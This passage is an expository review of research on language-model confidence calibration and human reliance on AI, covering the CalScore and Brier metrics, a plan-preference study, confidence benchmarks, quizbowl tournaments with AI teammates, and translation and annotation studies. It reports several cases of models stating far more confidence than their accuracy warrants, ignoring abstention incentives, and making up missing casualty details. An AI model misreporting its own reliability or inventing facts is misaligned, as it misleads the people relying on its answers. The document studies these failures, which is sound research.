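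A more serious problem, which the paper does not discuss, is that CalScore's formula rewards extreme confidence over accurate confidence. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, the expected value of *g*·*c* is *pc* − (1 − *p*)*c*, or (2*p* − 1)*c*. This is highest at *c* = 1 when *p* is above one half, and at *c* = 0 when *p* is below one half. The weighting by *h* doesn't change this, and neither does *r*, which always rises and is close to a straight line. A model with a 60% chance of being right scores an average of 0.12 if it reports 60% confidence and 0.20 if it reports 100%.

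The Brier score, an older measure, does not have this problem. It is the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. For the same guess, reporting honest confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.24, while claiming certainty gives 0.40. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

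There is a case for decisive scores, since a user must eventually accept or reject an answer. Si and colleagues chose a measure that favours confidence near 0 or 1 for this reason, though they acknowledged that some uses call for a middling score. Quizbowl is one such use. An early buzz pays off on average when the player has more than a one-in-three chance of being right, so a player would want to know that a guess has a 40% chance. But CalScore gives the model a better score for reporting zero than for reporting 40%. Sung and colleagues call CalScore a "baseline" and say that it does not cover every form of miscalibration. Their record of who buzzed, when, and whether they were right does not depend on the formula and is more useful than the metric.

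### Plans people like and plans that help

Developers commonly train chatbots on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to predict their choices and then scores the chatbot's answers during training. This works only if people prefer what helps them. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, using step-by-step plans for solving problems.

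The researchers had four language models write a pair of plans for each of 300 multi-step maths and trivia questions. The plans told people what to work out or look up without giving any answers. The 126 participants first chose the plan they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly. The software then gave them one of the two at random. They followed it one step at a time, with a calculator or a web search, and had three minutes to answer. This produced 5,584 comparisons, which measured preference, and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan, which measured helpfulness.

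Each person could try a question with only one of its two plans, because after the first attempt they would know the answer. A plan might therefore look good only because skilled people happened to get it. To correct for this, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each person's skill and each item's difficulty together. Each item was a question paired with a plan. If a question was easier with plan A than with plan B, judging by accuracy and speed, they counted plan A as more helpful.

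The table shows how often each method picked the more helpful plan. A coin flip would be right 50% of the time.

| Method of choosing | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of users | 52% | 56% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 59% | 56% |
| Six reward models | 51–60% | 51–53% |
| GPT-4o carrying out the plans | 57% | 63% |

In the last row, GPT-4o acted as a simulated user, following each plan with similar tools and picking the one that worked better for it. This was the best method for trivia, but it still chose the wrong plan more than a third of the time. On trivia, all six reward models matched users' preferences (60–66%) better than they matched what helped users, but on maths only two did. A later study by Balepur, Boyd-Graber and others, listed on Boyd-Graber's University of Maryland page, also found that, for a tool that searches research papers, simulated users could not replace interviews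 with real ones.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so the label "more helpful" must sometimes be wrong, and even a perfect judge would fall short of 100%. If the two plans in a pair were equally good, there would be nothing to predict. But GPT-4o's 63% on trivia is unlikely to be luck, which suggests at least some of the differences were real.

Balepur and colleagues also made a comparison that doesn't depend on the labels. Because the software assigned plans at random, they could compare people who got the plan they had chosen with people who got the other one. The two groups' accuracy and speed were mostly about the same. People couldn't pick the better plan even for themselves, so differences in what people need don't fully explain the problem. However, they chose before trying either plan and might have chosen better afterwards.

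Users preferred plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. For trivia they also preferred plans that repeated words from the question, and for maths they preferred plans with less varied wording, which may look more structured. These features explained only about 12–14% of the variation in users' preferences, but 37% of the variation in the models' preferences on maths and 58% on trivia. They explained almost none of the variation in helpfulness. Shorter plans helped with trivia, however, so the preference for brevity was partly justified.

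Some flaws in plans appeared only when people used them. For a question about the film director Andrew Stanton, one plan told people to look up his "major films" and the other his "biggest box office hit". Users preferred the second, but searching for that phrase led five of them to *John Carter*, which was a flop. Everyone with the first plan answered correctly, compared with 67% of those with the second. In a sample of 100 failed attempts by people and GPT-4o to use the least helpful plans, most failures came from carrying out a correct step badly, which checking the plans for errors would not have caught.

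### Calibration in newer models

The models in both papers are old, and some newer ones give much better confidence estimates. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that only a person who had been there could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent model, at 0.367.

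One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, had a Brier score of 0.105. The volunteer answered 70.5% of questions correctly, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Brier scores reward both accuracy and calibration, so the volunteer must have made up for lower accuracy by judging better which answers were right. Sung and colleagues found the same pattern, though one person is very little evidence.

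Models from different companies also differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on nearly every answer but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the ordinary questions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Confidence scores also depend on how researchers obtain them. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that average confidence calculated from word probabilities ranged from 0.15 to 0.73 depending on the prompt. A threshold like the one in the quizbowl matches may therefore fail in a new setting.

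Another approach is to reward models for reporting their confidence accurately. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), by Balepur, Boyd-Graber and others, tested 31 models on multiple-choice questions using scoring rules from education. Under one rule, a model reports low, medium or high confidence. A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 points, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6, so "high" is the best choice only when the model is more than 80% sure, and "low" is best below 67%. GPT models mostly reported high confidence. Most models reported less confidence on the hardest set of questions, so their confidence partly tracked difficulty. But the models' ranking under this rule was almost the same as their ranking by accuracy.

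Another rule lets models abstain. With four choices, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses a third of a point and abstaining scores zero. GPT models rarely abstained. They were right to answer, because a blind guess also scores zero on average and any hint of the answer raises that average, so their behavior is not evidence of overconfidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) provides a better test. It made the penalties for errors so large that models should have abstained often, but several leading models almost never did. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) found that an added instruction made small open models abstain more often but did not make them follow the confidence threshold they were given.

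The scoring rule that lets a model keep trying until it is right best matched the rankings on LLM Arena, a site where users vote for the answers they prefer. *Check The Scoreboard* counts this match as an advantage. Given the study of plans, however, agreement with users' votes is weak evidence that a scoring rule identifies the models that help people most.

A model's confidence can be far too high and still be useful for choosing between options. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open mathematical conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that passed their checks, it gave itself an average chance of 62% but settled only 9, or 10%. Letting the model choose the problems probably made its overconfidence look worse, because the list would favour problems whose difficulty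 it had underestimated. Still, it settled 4 of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70.

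## 2026: when expert teams rely on AI teammates

The GRACE matches suggested that experienced quizbowl players are better than language models at telling when they know an answer. In June 2025, Boyd-Graber's group put players and models on the same teams, much as he had proposed in 2017. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on two tournaments, one in person and one online, in which 23 experienced players in nine teams played 24 matches with AI teammates. The title was one team's catchphrase for taking an AI's answer, borrowed from a Carrie Underwood song.

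The tournaments measured two kinds of reliance. *Delegation* is letting an AI act without first seeing its answer, and *adoption* is taking an AI's answer as one's own after seeing it. Delegation depends on knowing how good the AI is in general, while adoption also depends on judging the particular answer.

### The draft

The AI teammates came from a four-week open competition. Entrants built agents, which here are programs that consult one or more language models and return an answer. Gor and colleagues count 16 agents, apparently because each of the eight teammates they describe had one agent for each type of question.

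Before a round, every team drafted two AI teammates. The lowest-scoring team picked first and the highest-scoring team picked last, then the order reversed for the second pick. Players knew the AIs only by nicknames, such as RodeRunner and Magicarp, and had to learn their strengths by watching them play. The teams' preferences roughly matched how many points the AIs earned, with a rank correlation of 0.76 in person and 0.57 online (1 would be a perfect match). Because each tournament had only eight AIs, the online correlation could be due to chance.

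A match had 20 "tossups", the usual quizbowl questions. Humans and AIs could both buzz on them under the usual scoring, but a wrong buzz also shut the player's whole team out of the question. The team that answered a tossup correctly earned a "bonus", a set of three related questions worth 10 points each.

### Muting as a measure of delegation

A team could mute an AI teammate before any tossup, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the match, but the team still saw its suggestions on bonuses. In one match, an AI buzzed on a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and its teammates immediately asked to mute it.

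The 387 "delegation decisions" in the paper's abstract are responses to tossups. The number of mutings was about 150.

AI buzzes were wrong 29.4% of the time, and human buzzes 20.0%. A buzz with a 70.6% chance of being right still earns 5.6 points on average, so muting helps only if an AI is much less accurate than that or buzzes on questions its teammates would have answered anyway. Teams seemed to mute sensibly, doing so less when an AI had recently been accurate and up to 30% more on topics that were hard for AIs, such as music and spatial reasoning.

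Gor and colleagues estimated how each team would have scored if it had muted at other times or not at all. Eight of the nine teams gained by muting, and those eight captured 79% of the gain available to a team that knew every question and every AI buzz in advance. The exception was a strong team that muted too aggressively. The estimates are uncertain because nobody knows whether a human would have answered a question that an AI got wrong first. They also leave out the bonus, which is worth up to three times as much as the tossup.

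Only 9% of mutings came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. The early ones were early by an average of 9.8 questions. The paper also reports that the average muting was 3.4 questions too early, which is impossible on these figures. The early mutings alone would make the average only about 1.8 questions early (0.18 × 9.8), and the late ones would reduce that. It is therefore unclear whether the teams delegated too much or too little overall.

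### Answering before seeing the AI

On each part of a bonus, the human players first agreed on an answer without help. They then saw answers from their two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. Only the final answer counted for points.

In one part, the team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, and it said nitrogen. RodeRunner reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon, with 93% confidence. Magicarp answered nitrogen with 87% confidence and explained it clearly. The team kept its answer and scored 10 points. If it had chosen the answer with the higher confidence score, it would have switched to carbon.

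Because teams committed to an answer first, Gor and colleagues could see what the AI changed. They recorded 1,440 of these decisions:

| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of its two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better of its two AIs, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams' final answers were better than those of either the people or the AIs alone, which readers of ChatGPT's explanations had not achieved in the 2024 study. The teams also did better than they would have by always picking the better of the two AIs' answers, so the players must have contributed knowledge of their own. In 5.5% of cases, a team's final answer was right even though its first answer and both AIs' answers were wrong.

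The rise from 42.8% to 81.7% probably overstates what the AIs contributed. Teams had little reason to work hard on their first answers, because those answers earned no points and the teams knew that help was coming. They also got a second chance to discuss the question. A comparison group that held the second discussion without AI would have shown how much the extra discussion helped.

### How often teams relied too much or too little

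Gor and colleagues report underreliance of 3.9% and overreliance of 1.7%. Their appendix defines underreliance as how often a team kept its first answer when that answer was wrong and the right one appeared somewhere in the AIs' output, including the explanations. Overreliance is how often a team switched answers when its first answer was right and at least one AI was wrong.

They also report that teams adopted 94.4% of correct AI answers and did not adopt the other 5.6%. That share can be higher than the underreliance rate because it also includes teams that switched from one wrong answer to another instead of keeping their first answer. When the AIs disagreed and the team did not know the answer, the team picked the correct AI 83.3% of the time.

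The denominators are a bigger problem. An appendix table lists 998 decisions for the underreliance rate and 666 for the overreliance rate. These groups cannot overlap, yet they total 1,664, more than the 1,440 decisions in the study. The 666 also evidently include decisions in which both AIs agreed with the team's correct answer, so neither could have misled the team.

The percentages correspond to about 39 cases of underreliance and 11 of overreliance, and other figures in the paper allow a rough correction. The team or an AI had the right answer in 81.2% of decisions, and the team had it in 42.8%, so only an AI was right in the remaining 38.4%, or about 550 decisions. The 39 misses are 7% of these, or somewhat less if one adds the cases where the right answer appeared only in an explanation. For overreliance, at least one AI was wrong in between 245 and 307 of the 666 decisions, so 11 errors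 would be about 4%. The underreliance rate is still higher, but by less than the published rates suggest, and the comparison is based on only about 50 errors by nine teams.

The averages also don't show how much confident and unsure teams differed. In most of the 998 decisions, the team had no first answer or doubted the one it had, and in those cases it failed to take the AI's help only 1.1% of the time. When the team was confident in a wrong answer, it failed to take the help 16.9% of the time (30 of 178).

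### What misled the teams

Underreliance was highest when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other AI had the right one. This happened in only 31 decisions, but teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of them (64.5%), which accounted for half of all the underreliance in the study.

Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But a team in this position doesn't know which AI is right, and an AI's agreement with the team's own answer is good evidence for that answer. The same table implies at least 183 decisions in which a team was right, one AI agreed with it and the other did not. Counting these and the 31 together, when either the shared answer or the other AI's answer was right, it was the shared one about six times out of seven. Keeping the shared answer was therefore a good rule, though it sometimes failed. Some bias may remain, since confident teams kept the wrong answer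 in 17 of 21 cases and unsure teams in 3 of 10.

The paper also says that teams gave up more than 10% of their correct answers when both AIs agreed on a wrong one. But its table shows no case in which a team gave up a correct answer when the AIs agreed with each other. The nearest figure is 12.9% (8 of 62), for decisions in which neither AI supported the team's correct answer.

One of the researchers watched the recordings and noted the reasons players gave for changing their answers. Teams relied on agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of these decisions and on their own knowledge in 35.0%. They rarely went by explanations (4.4%) or confidence scores (2.2%). Teams that chose by confidence were right 52.3% of the time according to the main text, or 54.5% according to the appendix, where the figure comes from about 11 decisions, too few to show that confidence was useless. Comparing scores is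 still risky, as the nitrogen question shows, because different people built the agents and nothing ensured that 93% from one meant the same as 93% from another.

Gor and colleagues then measured 57 features of the AIs' explanations and tested how well each one, by itself, predicted whether the answer was correct and whether players chose it. Understanding of the question predicted correctness with 76% accuracy, and coherent reasoning with 72%. More superficial features predicted players' choices: quotation marks (70%), similarity in meaning to the question (66%) and words shared with it (63%). Only grounding in evidence, meaning that the explanation cited specific clues, ranked high as a predictor of both.

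In one online match, Magicarp agreed with the players' answer with 95% confidence, while another AI gave a different answer with 80% confidence. One player said, "I trust [the other AI's] citation more", because it quoted the question itself. The team switched to that AI's answer, which was correct.

These results are correlations. An explanation may cite clues well because the question is easy, and teams may be more willing to switch on easy questions. The same doubt applies to the finding that explanations citing specific clues were associated with 12% more switching away from wrong answers. GPT-4o rated the explanations for understanding and coherence, and may have rated them higher when it recognized the answer as correct. That would make these features look more useful than they would be to a player who doesn't know the answer.

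### Recommendations and limits

The paper recommends that designers:

- let users switch AI help on and off by topic or difficulty;
- put confidence scores from different models on a common scale;
- show users a running record of where the AI has succeeded and failed;
- highlight the AI's confident answers in areas where the user is usually weak;
- tie explanations to specific evidence in the question.

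None of these recommendations was tested by giving it to some teams and not others. The common scale makes sense because teams had to compare scores from separately built systems. The advice on evidence is plausible too, but players already favoured explanations with quotations, so a well-chosen quotation might also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

The case for a running record depends on teams learning from experience. When the AIs disagreed, teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. But rounds had different themes and the playoffs excluded weaker teams, so learning may explain only part of the rise.

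The writers also tried to make the questions hard for both people and AIs while giving each a chance to cover the other's weaknesses, which left more room for teamwork than ordinary questions might. Of the bonus questions, 45% were harder for the people and 11% for the AIs.

The models are now old. Those that played tossups included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the bonus advice came from GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and several smaller models. The results come from experts whose AI advice was wrong about 40% of the time. With stronger models, the AI alone might beat these teams' 81.7%, and players would have fewer errors to correct.

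### Boyd-Graber's public account

In May 2026, Boyd-Graber told Terp that AI "is banking on trust that it hasn't earned". He also thought people believe in themselves less than they should. To him, the worst case was when a team had the right answer but gave it up for the AI's wrong one.

The remark about unearned trust fits the tournaments, where AIs gave answers like "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The claim about self-belief is harder to reconcile with the paper, because teams kept wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones, and confident teams gave up only 1.3% of their right answers.

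The two accounts are partly compatible because the errors have different consequences. A team that ignores good advice does as well as it would have without the AI, while one that abandons a right answer does worse. It is reasonable to worry more about teams abandoning right answers, even if that happens less often.

The data support his claim of "too little self-belief" in one situation, when neither AI agreed with the team. In those cases, teams with a right answer gave it up 12.9% of the time, while teams with a wrong answer kept it only 2.0% of the time. But these teams were wrong far more often than right, so doubting themselves was usually wise. The evidence doesn't show that the players had too little self-belief in general.

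An earlier university article, Maryland Today's *Humans and AI Join Forces*, was closer to the eventual results. The researchers were still analysing the data. They had expected players to rely too much on AI, and were surprised that skilled players often trusted their own knowledge over a conflicting AI answer and were frequently right. But Boyd-Graber already emphasised that the challenge was to find the cases where AI "can lead you astray", and said that systems able to judge how likely they are to be wrong would be safer in fields such as medicine.

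### Translation, annotation and fact-checking

Quizbowl experts can check an AI's answer against what they know, but people who use machine translation often can't because they don't speak the language. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how such users decide which translations to doubt.

The 45 participants saw English machine translations of spoken French passages, each with a multiple-choice question that a separate AI would answer from the translation. For each sentence, participants could accept the machine translation or spend points on a professional one. A correct answer earned up to 12 points, minus any points spent on retranslation, and a wrong answer lost 6. The machine translation led to a wrong answer on 11 of the 16 passages, so someone who accepted every machine translation would have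 finished with −6 points.

Participants most easily learned to spot incomplete or unnatural sentences and errors caused by similar sounds or noisy speech. They had the most trouble learning that the system did worse on sports than on science. People with intermediate or fluent French improved with practice, but those with only basic French mostly did not and tended to pay for more retranslations instead.

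Han and colleagues also compared two aids, with 15 people in each condition:

| Aid | Questions answered correctly | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| Transcript of the French | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Highlighted translation errors | 70.0% | 38.5 |

Highlighting gave the highest accuracy and the lowest score because people often paid to replace whatever it marked. Judged by accuracy alone, it would have seemed the best aid. The program that produced the highlights also had access to a correct English version, which a real user's software would lack. Transcripts helped intermediate speakers most, raising their average score from 30.0 to 56.7. Fluent speakers scored lower with transcripts (54.2) than without them (71.0), perhaps because they listened less carefully. Each of these groups had only five or six people.

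Experts can better judge an AI's suggestion when they can check it against a document. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) worked with staff of the Global Terrorism Database, who read news reports and record details of each attack. The experts filled in nine fields for 212 groups of reports, with and without suggestions from a language model. They adopted about 60% of the suggestions and took 25% less time with them than without. Adoption ranged from 92% for the country to 40% for the location, which the instructions defined only vaguely.

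Gu and colleagues checked whether the experts were simply accepting the model's suggestions. Experts working without the suggestions gave the same answer as the model more than 55% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. The experts would therefore probably have reached most of the adopted suggestions themselves. The greater danger arises when a report leaves out a detail, such as the number of casualties. Most of the models tested recognized that the detail was missing only about a quarter of the time and otherwise made up an answer. The models were also much worse than the experts at deciding which reports described the same attack.

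In these studies, people decide when to consult or overrule an AI. *Um, Actually* (2026), by Senyi Zhang, Tasnim Kabir and Boyd-Graber, is about when an AI should interrupt people. Boyd-Graber's University of Maryland page describes their system, DIVER, as a fact-checker for a continuous stream of information, inspired by the online game show *Um, Actually*. DIVER picks out claims it can check, searches for evidence as the stream continues, and interrupts once it has enough. If it isn't confident early on, it waits for more context and then does a full revision. A quizbowl player makes much the same decision before buzzing. According to the page, the approach improved both the fact-checking and the timing of corrections.
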